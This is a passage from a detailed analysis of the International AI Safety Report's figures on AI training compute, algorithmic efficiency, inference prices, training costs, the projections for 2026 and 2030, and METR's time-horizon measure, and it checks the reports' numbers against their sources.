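The examples beside these rates suggest a third growth rate. Bengio's Interim Report says that the original Transformer of 2017 was trained on about 2 billion tokens, and models of 2023 on more than 3 trillion. That is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or 3.4x a year. Again, one endpoint is unusual, because Google built the first Transformer for translation, not as a general-purpose model.

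The boxes have no references, so the source of the 2.5x in the first two editions is unclear. The 2026 edition puts the figure in the body text and cites Epoch's study of whether developers will run out of human-written text. Readers can now trace the number, but the edition doesn't explain why it no longer gives the slower rate.

The discrepancy also affects estimates of how fast model size is growing. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so if compute grows 4x a year and data 2.5x, parameters grow 1.6x. With the lower data rate, they grow almost 1.9x. These estimates are approximate, because the rates may describe different sets of models. Anyone using the rates to predict future model size should choose one data rate and state its source.

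### How Ho and colleagues measured algorithmic efficiency

A developer could in principle look up its compute and data, but algorithmic efficiency has to be inferred, so the estimate depends heavily on a statistical model. Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models, from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. Around 231 of the models had all the information they needed. The models were scored on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word or part of a word. The test text came from three long-standing collections, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. The main analysis used no more than three models from any one paper, so that papers with many similar models would not make the result look more certain than it was.

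They started from a known scaling law for the loss *L*, a measure of prediction error closely related to perplexity:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other symbols are constants. The law does not account for better algorithms, so Ho and colleagues extended it by assuming that each parameter and each token becomes more useful by a constant percentage every year. A 2020 model with a billion parameters might then perform like a 2015 model with several billion. They tested around 90 versions of this approach and chose one that predicted held-out results well.

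The model gives one doubling time for the effectiveness of parameters and one for data. As compute is proportional to parameters times data, the two combine as follows:

1/*T*(compute) = 1/*T*(parameters) + 1/*T*(data)

For example, if parameters became twice as effective every 15 months and data every 19 months, the compute needed for a given performance would halve every 8.4 months, which is also the study's median result. The abstract rounds this to 8 months, with a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months, and the main text gives the lower limit as 4.5 months.

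The 2025 Report converts the halving time into an improvement of 3x a year, and then into 27x by the end of 2026. It does not give the starting date, but 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, so the period must be three years. The table shows what the original figures imply.

| Time for required compute to halve | Improvement per year | Improvement over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8x | 6x |
| 8.4 months | 2.7x | 20x |
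| 8 months | 2.8x | 22.6x |
| 5 months | 5.3x | 147x |
| 4.5 months | 6.3x | 256x |

Rounding 2.8x up to 3x before cubing it inflates the three-year total by about a fifth. This error is small compared with the interval, which runs from 6x to 147x even with the rounded limits. The actual gain could be four or five times smaller or larger than the 27x a policymaker might plan for and still fall within that interval. The box in the 2025 Report does mention the higher uncertainty, but the sentence with the 27x figure gives no range.

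The 2026 Report restores the range but misstates what its upper bound implies. It suggests that if progress continues at the upper bound of current estimates, models could reach equivalent capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. The upper bound is 6x a year, which would reduce the compute needed about 1,300-fold over four years. A reduction of 10 to 100 times is closer to what the lower and central estimates imply, since 2x a year gives 16x and 3x a year gives 81x. Elsewhere in the section, the report refers to a yearly "performance gain" of 2x to 6x, which is also misleading because the study measured savings in compute.

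The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning. The 2025 Report cites a review of 16 such methods, which improved models about as much as five times more pre-training compute would have, and generally cost less than 1% as much as the original training. As developers get more of their gains from these methods, the 3x figure covers a smaller part of progress.

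### Research that revises the estimate

The statistical model treats better algorithms as a multiplier that rises steadily with time and is the same for small and large models. Ho and colleagues knew this might be wrong, because some inventions could instead change the exponents in the scaling law and so help large models more than small ones. They tried versions of their model that allowed for this, and those fitted the data almost as well as the one they chose, so they could not really tell from the data which version was right.

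Gundlach and colleagues trained models to investigate which inventions produced the 22,000-fold total gain in efficiency that the earlier paper reported for 2012 to 2023. Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of both papers.

The team first took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made less than a 2x difference each, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7x advantage over an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one step at a time, but the actual combined advantage was 7.9x. Even after adding other inventions from the literature, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

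They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind almost all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, whereas replacing the smaller components made about the same difference at every size.

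Extending these curves to the scale of 2023 models gives a total gain of 3,360x over an LSTM. The switch to the Transformer (352x) and a better balance between model size and data (3.7x) together account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Developers adopted the better balance after Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study in 2022.

The result is still well below 22,000x, but the researchers left out gains from better training data and better ways of splitting text into tokens because they considered the estimates too uncertain. If those gains matched the highest figures they mention and all the gains multiplied together, the total would rise to about 17,000x. That is probably too high, because their experiments suggest that gains rarely combine this way.

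A separate critique is that newer models in the original data tend to be both larger and better designed, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of design. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Spread over 11 years, that reduction would lower the rate from 2.5x a year to about 2x, which is still at the lower end of the range in the 2026 Report.

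The finding about scale matters more for policy. If small models gained less than 100x between 2012 and 2023, their efficiency improved by at most about 1.5x a year. According to the first two editions, algorithmic progress lets researchers and companies build more capable models on a limited hardware budget. This is partly true, but a university group with a small budget may have gained far less than the headline rate suggests. The finding also makes it risky to multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency as if they were independent. If much of the efficiency gain appears only because developers keep training larger models, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow efficiency gains.

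There are good reasons not to replace the old estimate with the new one yet. The largest Transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model of 2023, so the 3,360x figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The team also had to assume which training recipes developers had used. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, had data from real models covering more than eight orders of magnitude in compute. For now, 3x a year is a reasonable estimate of the efficiency gains the largest developers saw up to 2023, while their compute was also growing fast. The 2026 Report, published a few months after the new paper, still cites only the 2024 study for its efficiency rate.

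### The falling price of using a model

The price of using a trained model is easier to observe because companies publish it. The 2025 Report says that prices at a given level of capability have fallen by "multiple orders of magnitude". In its main example, generating a million words cost about $25 with GPT-3 in 2022 and almost $1 with Meta's Llama 2 7B in 2023. That is about a 25-fold drop, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, so the example supports a weaker claim than "multiple orders of magnitude".

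The accompanying chart shows how many words a dollar buys at three levels of performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. It pairs GPT-3 with Llama 2 7B at about 44% accuracy, Mistral Large with GPT-4o mini at 82%, and the original GPT-4 with o1-mini at 86%. All the test scores and prices come from companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and the hosting firm Together, and none come from Epoch AI. The report marks the references to company sources with asterisks.

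The caption and text acknowledge that the chart is mainly an illustration, because scores and prices depend on how people test the models. They also note that a company can lower its prices by cutting its profit margin, without any technical progress, and that o1-mini writes long chains of reasoning that users pay for but cannot see, so a dollar buys fewer useful words than the chart suggests. One could add that 44% is a low threshold on a test where guessing gives 25%, and that two models with that score may differ a lot in practice.

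The price drop also partly reflects a smaller model, so it does not measure algorithmic efficiency in training. The cost of generating text depends heavily on model size, and Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters, 25 times fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. But Meta used more training compute relative to the model's size, to get a model that was much cheaper to run. It trained Llama 2 7B on about 2 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the original GPT-3. By the usual rule of thumb, total training compute therefore fell less than fourfold, from about 3.2 × 10²³ to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

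Cost per question would be a fairer comparison than cost per word, because a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it needs many words to answer. Bengio notes in the 2025 Report that the measured price drop depends on the benchmark and the level of performance. A price claim should therefore name the benchmark, the score and the dates.

### The rising cost of training runs

Using a model of fixed ability is getting cheaper, but training the most advanced models is getting more expensive. If training compute grows 4x a year and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, the rates given in the 2025 Report, spending on the largest training runs has to grow roughly 3x a year. The Epoch study of training costs that Nestor Maslej co-wrote found a somewhat slower increase, about 2.4x a year since 2016. Gains from simpler number formats, which the 1.35x may not fully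 include, could explain part of the difference.

The trend sections of Bengio's Interim Report note that large technology companies have enough cash to scale up the latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but they don't give the cost of a run. The 2026 Report states that current frontier runs cost approximately $500 million in compute alone, and that the next generation may need $1 billion to $10 billion.

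Both references for these figures are from Epoch, and one analyses a single model, xAI's Grok 4. The plural "runs" may therefore be a generalisation from one expensive case. The projection for the next generation has no date, which makes it hard to test. If costs triple every year, the cost of a run would rise from $500 million to $1 billion in about eight months, and to $10 billion in two years and nine months.

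The 2026 Report also says that DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model for about $10,000 and that the company did not report the cost of pre-training. The second claim is wrong, because DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives about $5.3 million for pre-training and $5.6 million for the whole process, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. These amounts exclude earlier research and experiments. The $10,000 figure is not comparable with the $500 million figure, because the first covers only the last and cheapest stage of one project and the second covers the full compute bill of another.

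The full cost of a training run is only part of what a developer spends. In the same section, the International AI Safety Report cites an Epoch analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024, which found that most of the company's compute went on experiments. The first two editions also mention an estimate that running its finished models cost OpenAI $700,000 a day, which the Interim Report dates to April 2023 and the 2025 Report only to 2023. OpenAI was growing rapidly that year, so a figure for April may be a poor guide to the rest of the year.

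## Projecting training runs to 2026 and 2030

The first two editions of the Report extrapolate recent growth in training compute. The Interim Report projects that, if recent trends continue, developers will train some models by the end of 2026 with 40x to 100x the compute of the most compute-intensive models published in 2023. The 2025 Report changes this to roughly 100x and adds a projection of 10,000x by 2030. Few of the Report's other statements about the future include both a number and a deadline. The end of 2026 is now only weeks away, so the projection for that year can be provisionally assessed.

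### The arithmetic and the baseline

At 4x a year, training compute grows 64x in three years. The Interim Report's limits of 40x and 100x correspond to 3.4x and 4.6x a year, modestly below and above that trend. The 2025 Report drops the lower limit and projects only the 100x figure.

Both editions are less clear about where the growth starts. The 2025 Report compares future runs with "2023's most compute-intensive models" in its summary, but with GPT-4 in its body text. The Interim Report also refers to models published in 2023 in its summary, but its section on future progress refers to those "currently published", which would mean May 2024. By the end of 2026, growth of 4x a year gives about 190x if it starts from GPT-4's release in March 2023, 64x if it starts from the end of 2023, and 37x if it starts from May 2024.

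The phrase about 2023's most compute-intensive models could also refer to at least three models: Inflection AI's Inflection-2, trained with 10²⁵ FLOP; OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP; and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 but released it two months later. If an announcement counts as publication, Gemini Ultra is the literal baseline in both summaries.

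### Scoring the 2026 projection

As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, a July 2025 model, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares this run with each baseline.

| Baseline | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 as a multiple | Compute needed for 40x | Compute needed for 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 50x | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
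| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 24x | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 10x | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 5.0 × 10²⁷ |

Whether Grok 4 falls within the Interim Report's range depends on the baseline. It does when compared with Inflection-2, but it reaches only 60% of the lower limit when compared with GPT-4 and a quarter of it when compared with Gemini Ultra. No known training run reaches the 2025 Report's figure of roughly 100x from any of the three baselines.

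These ratios are central estimates, and the Report gives a factor-of-five margin of error for undisclosed models. If that margin is applied to GPT-4 alone, Grok 4 used between 5x and 119x as much compute as GPT-4, with a central estimate of 24x. For Gemini Ultra, the central estimate is 10x and the range is 2x to 50x. Inflection-2 needs no such margin because its developer published the figure, but the estimate for Grok 4 could be wrong too. If the errors in two estimates are independent, the combined margin is roughly tenfold, so the comparison with GPT-4 could show either a clear success or a clear miss. A factor of five is probably too pessimistic for Grok 4, since Epoch AI rates its estimate for the previous model, Grok-3, as high-precision. With a factor of two, Grok 4 used between 25x and 100x as much compute as Inflection-2.

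The record for training compute grew on trend until mid-2025, rising about 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4 and about 4.3x a year from Gemini Ultra to Grok 4. The shortfall arose after that, because no larger run has become publicly known. At 4x a year, the record would have risen another fivefold between July 2025 and September 2026.

Either developers stopped making their largest training runs much larger, or they kept doing so without disclosing it. Public data is not enough to tell which. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the newest from around mid-2025, and gives no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Estimating compute from benchmark scores does not supply the missing figures. Epoch's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute, and its researchers do not make them for reasoning models, which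 also gain from using more compute at inference.

The projection has not come true on the public record, but a single undisclosed run could change that. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use 100 times as much compute as Inflection-2, 48 times as much as GPT-4 and 20 times as much as Gemini Ultra. The Interim Report's projection could then reasonably count as successful on two of these baselines, and the 2025 Report's on one. The Interim Report also projected that training methods would use compute 3 to 20 times more efficiently by the end of 2026. This projection is even harder to score because nobody has measured the latest models' efficiency in a comparable way.

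### The study behind the 2030 projection

It is too early to check the 10,000x projection against outcomes, but researchers can assess whether a run of that size is physically possible. For this, the 2025 Report relies on *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 Epoch AI study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. They start from the largest training runs of the time, about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assume six more years of growth at 4x a year. This gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times their estimate for GPT-4. They note that GPT-4's training compute exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text, by a similar factor.

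The researchers then examine four possible constraints separately: electric power, chip production, training data and communication delays. For each, they estimate what a developer could obtain by 2030 and convert that into the largest training run it would allow. Their inputs come from industry forecasts and historical trends, supplemented by their own guesses. Each input has a low, middle and high value, and a simulation draws random combinations of them. Inputs can be correlated, so fast growth in chip production, for example, tends to go with fast growth in power supply. The researchers also assume that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can get about 10% to 40% of the available chips and power.

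| Constraint | Estimated supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000x to 100,000x |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000x to 250,000x |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000x to 10 million x |
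| Communication delays | Does not apply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 150,000x to 5 million x |

Sevilla and colleagues expect power to limit training runs first. They begin with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. However, the researchers expect chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler number formats to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

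A single campus might have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so a run on this scale would probably have to span several sites. In the central case, US data centres grow from 40 GW to 90 GW of capacity, of which 30 GW is available for AI. The leading company gets a third of that and puts 80% of its share into one run, giving about 8 GW. Sevilla and colleagues deliberately leave out a crash programme to build power stations. They think developers could afford it, but new transmission lines typically take about ten years.

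The 2025 Report seems to present an estimate of power supply as a requirement. Bengio writes that the largest runs in 2030 "will need 1–5 gigawatts (GW) of power", but in the study that range is what one campus could provide. A 1 GW campus would support a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, only 500 times GPT-4's training compute. A 5 GW campus could support 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but only in a run of more than 300 days, longer than the nine months the study allows elsewhere.

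Specialised memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor limit chip production more than the silicon itself does. Epoch AI expects production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its middle scenario, one developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 45,000 times GPT-4. The 2025 Report gives the limit as 100,000 times GPT-4, more than twice the study's central estimate. The difference may come from rounding to the nearest power of ten. It doesn't affect the conclusion, since the projected run would need only about 20 million H100 equivalents.

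Communication delays matter because a model learns from its data in batches, and the chips must finish each batch before starting the next. Within a batch, they must also finish each layer of the model before starting the next. In one of the study's simpler calculations, each multiplication step takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including the time to share results within a server. A layer needs eight such steps per batch, or about 110 microseconds. These delays add up because a larger model has more layers and needs more batches. With batches of 60 million tokens and a nine-month limit, the largest possible run would be about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Slower connections between servers reduce this, which is why the range in the table starts lower.

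The 2025 Report puts this barrier at 10,000 to 10 million times GPT-4's training compute, citing the Epoch study and a second source. The lower end is well below the study's 150,000x, so it probably comes from the second source. If the lower end is right, communication delays would stop growth at exactly the size projected for 2030. The Report mentions that these delays could limit growth over the next decade, but its chart of the four constraints uses only Epoch's more favourable estimates.

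### When human-written text runs out

Data is the most uncertain of the four constraints. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text and will grow by half by 2030. The largest known training datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. A balanced training run uses roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so the amount of data grows with the square root of compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, more than the indexed web of 2030. Developers also discard most of the text they collect, about 85% in the case of FineWeb, a public dataset.

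On the 4x trend, Sevilla and colleagues expected developers to run out of new text in about five years, or around 2029. The Interim Report gives a similar date, noting that some researchers expect shortages of high-quality online text to slow scaling by 2030. The 2025 Report says growing demand could exhaust human-written internet text by then. Epoch's separate study of human-written text gives a range of 2026 to 2032. Its first version, from 2022, had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, so these dates could change again.

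Developers can get more out of a limited supply of text. According to the Interim Report, training on the same text four times helps roughly as much as training on four times the text, although further repetition helps less. Training on computer code improved performance on ordinary language about as much as doubling the language data.

Images and video could add to the supply of training data. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that there are about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, and treat each image or second of video as equivalent to 22 tokens of text. This adds about 400 trillion tokens, nearly doubling the supply. But 22 is a guess within a range of 2 to 290, and it is unclear how much a language model learns from video.

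The study leaves out synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate. Synthetic data works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Bengio warns that it may not work where checking an output takes months of experiments, as in medical research. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that using synthetic data for a whole training run could double the compute required.

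The 2025 Report makes another mistake in this passage. It says that multimodal data could support runs a thousand to ten million times larger than GPT-4's, and that these runs would require "roughly ten times the data". By the square-root rule, they would need about 32 to 3,200 times the data.

### Feasible versus likely

Sevilla and colleagues asked whether developers could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They did not assess whether developers would choose to invest the hundreds of billions of dollars needed for the chips and buildings. The 2025 Report makes the same distinction in its body text. It calls continued scaling "technically feasible" but says it is unclear whether the economic returns would justify the expense.

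The box at the start of the section is less carefully worded. It says that if recent trends continue, developers "will train" models with these amounts of compute, and then that such scaling is "likely feasible", depending on investment and policy. Each statement is defensible, but a quick reader could easily conclude that a 10,000x increase by 2030 is likely, rather than likely to be feasible. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a run of this size is 80% likely to be feasible, and developers are 50% likely to pay for it if it is, the chance that it happens is only 40%.

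The feasibility finding is uncertain. The lower ends of the ranges for power, chips and data are all below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a shortage of any one of them would break the trend. Some assumptions also look generous given later work. Epoch AI has since estimated that AI power demand is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models). If the leading company put a third of its AI power into one run instead of 80%, the central estimate would fall from 8 GW to about 3.3 GW, little more than half of what the run needs. The company could, however, free up power for the run by pausing other work for a few months.

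Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but they can't keep adding to it indefinitely. If a run would take more than about nine months, it makes more sense to wait for better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027.

Epoch AI's later and broader report, *AI in 2030* (2025), still finds that the trends could continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a departure from these trends include a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research. Of these, only the shortages are physical constraints like those in the 2024 study.

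### After the shift to reinforcement learning and inference scaling

The 2024 study treats a training run mainly as pre-training, but the later-stage gains that the First Key Update describes came especially from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, often in mathematics or programming, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning and inference scaling both need compute, but neither requires pre-training runs to keep growing at the same rate.

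GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, is the clearest example. Earlier GPT models each used around a hundred times more training compute than the last, and another such step would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late-2025 article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimates in the article that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, when the company also needed chips for its users and experiments. Reinforcement learning offered comparable gains for much less compute.

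In the article, You and others see this as a pause. They expect new data centres to relieve the shortage of chips, and reinforcement learning to give smaller returns per dollar as developers spend more on it. Epoch's researchers thought its growth could not continue for much more than a year, and You did not expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. This forecast, made about ten months after the 2025 Report came out, effectively meant that the Report's projection would not come true on time from most baselines.

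The 2026 Report adjusts to this change by describing several paths to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, continue at about its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI systems speed up AI research. The report treats compute as one driver among several, while noting that developers are investing heavily in it. Describing several paths is better than giving a single multiple, but the projections are much harder to score.

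The 2026 Report's higher rate of compute growth, 5x a year, is hard to reconcile with the older feasibility study. Five years of growth at that rate from Grok 4 would give a training run of about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in mid-2030. This is eight times the run that Sevilla and colleagues considered feasible and close to the top of the range they estimated power supply would allow. Their study therefore doesn't show that growth of 5x a year is feasible through 2030.

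### Chip sales and data centres in 2026

Developers can hide the size of a training run more easily than the chips and buildings it needs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a web page of the group's recent findings, gives growth rates for chips and for the computing capacity of the largest data centre. Its *AI data centers* gives a growth rate for power. The last row of the table shows what the 2025 Report's projection now requires, counting from Grok 4 and using GPT-4 as the baseline.

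| Quantity | Doubling time | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | 2.5x |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3x |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 10 months | 2.3x |
| Training compute needed to reach 10,000x GPT-4 by the end of 2030 | 7.6 months | 3.0x |

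The 2030 projection is still achievable because it no longer requires training compute to grow 4x a year. The largest data centres are growing slightly faster than required, and chip sales are growing slightly slower. If the total stock of chips keeps growing 2.6x a year, the rate Epoch AI measured over the past year, a single training run in 2030 would need about twice the share of the world's AI computing capacity that it takes today. If training compute instead grew 4x a year from Grok 4, a run would need more than ten times today's share, which is much less plausible.

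The chip constraint looks looser than it did in 2024. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 16 million H100s by the third quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 2024 study estimated that the projected run would require a world total of about 100 million, which the stock would pass in the second half of 2027 if it kept growing at the recent pace. Power is also on course. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, uses about 1.1 GW and has the computing power of 700,000 H100s. If the record for power use at a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it would reach 6 GW in about two years.

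The same site can be used to check the 2026 projection. At 40% of their top speed, 700,000 H100s would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than 100 times the estimate for GPT-4. At least one developer could therefore probably have met the 2025 Report's projection, measured from GPT-4, by 2026. If none has, the most likely reason is that developers chose to use their chips for something else.

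AI companies have so far found the money to keep scaling. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its spending is growing about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x, but no company can keep that up for long. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis posted on a forum, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly from some point between 2027 and 2029, around the time natural text runs out. Matching the increase in compute of the six years after ChatGPT's release might then take 20 to 25 years. This is only one forecast, but it agrees with the 2025 Report, where Bengio considers it more likely that scaling at today's pace will become infeasible after the 2020s.

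### Compute as a guide to capability

Even if developers reach 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, a government may not be able to judge from that figure what the models can do. Sceptics can point out that the largest training run has not produced the best model. Grok 4 used more compute than any other known model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. In the Transformer article, You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

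Defenders of compute reply that these comparisons mix different training methods. With the same method, more compute has reliably produced better models, and a developer with weaker methods can waste a large budget. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggests in the same article that xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result. This is a good reply, but it also means that compute alone isn't enough to rank models from different companies.

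Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict the next token, but the abilities that matter to governments can be hard to infer from that. Some abilities appear only in larger models, and researchers disagree about how far ahead they can predict them. Scaling also occasionally makes models worse at some tasks. The Interim Report describes larger models that were more likely to complete a well-known phrase from memory when the user had asked for a new ending. Some of these declines reversed in still larger models.

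The main scaling laws have held over million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute, and scores on broad benchmarks have generally risen as compute increased. The 2025 Report notes that nobody has established that the laws have broken down, despite news reports that they have. It also says the laws are not guaranteed to hold at larger scales. Even if they do, experts disagree about whether scaling could lead to human-level AI.

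The most serious problem with training compute today is probably that it leaves out inference scaling, a developer's experiments and the effect of cheap improvements made after pre-training. According to the Interim Report, those improvements in some cases had a greater effect than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The amount of experimentation is hard to guess from the final run. Epoch AI used stock market filings to compare final runs with total research compute at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Only MiniMax fitted the expectation that companies that are catching up might need fewer experiments.

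One response is to estimate all the compute a company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five leading developers, covering research, training and inference. These estimates avoid the question of which stage of development produced a model's capabilities, and they depend less on what a company discloses about any one model. But they measure inputs, so a government that wants to know what AI systems can do still needs to test the systems.

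## Summarising how long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizons are the Report's simplest measure of what AI systems can do. A time horizon is easy to quote, because everyone knows what an hour of work is, but it is also easy to misread. In October 2025, the First Key Update gave the leading systems a time horizon of over two hours. In February 2026, the 2026 Report said that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour. Agents had not become worse between the two publications, which almost certainly used different success rates. That difference changes the number by a factor of about five.

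### How METR measures a time horizon

METR developed the measure because AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a job but to struggle with long sequences of steps, according to the group's announcement, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method, which has five steps:

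1. Collect tasks of very different lengths that a computer can score automatically. The original set had 170: 66 very short ones of 1 to 30 seconds, 97 that take between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 machine learning research problems of eight hours each.
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks and time them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of 30 minutes and two hours give a length of one hour.
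3. Run each AI system on the same tasks, about eight times per task, and record each run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the system's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.
5. Plot the horizons of leading systems against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

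The curve in step 4 has this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gave GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). These two points imply a β of about 0.81. The curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. If the same curve held at the extremes, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

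A model's chance of success at its 50% horizon varies from task to task, even among tasks of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group posts its results, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

One of the three-second tasks is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes a human nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

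### The original study and Time Horizon 1.1

The original study covered 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached 110 minutes. In the revised version of the paper, which includes o3, Kwa and colleagues find that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

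In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to the task set, removed 15 and revised 53. The table compares the old and new sets, using figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The long-run doubling time in the first column is slightly shorter than 207 days because the column includes models that METR tested after the original paper.

| | Original task set | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
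| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks that METR timed with humans | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run rate did not change, but recent growth looks faster with the new tasks. This is partly because the estimates for older models fell, by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend. The extra tasks also narrowed the intervals, but the intervals are still wide. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

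METR released the new figures on 29 January 2026, five days before the 2026 Report came out and probably too late to be used in it.

### Three editions, three measures

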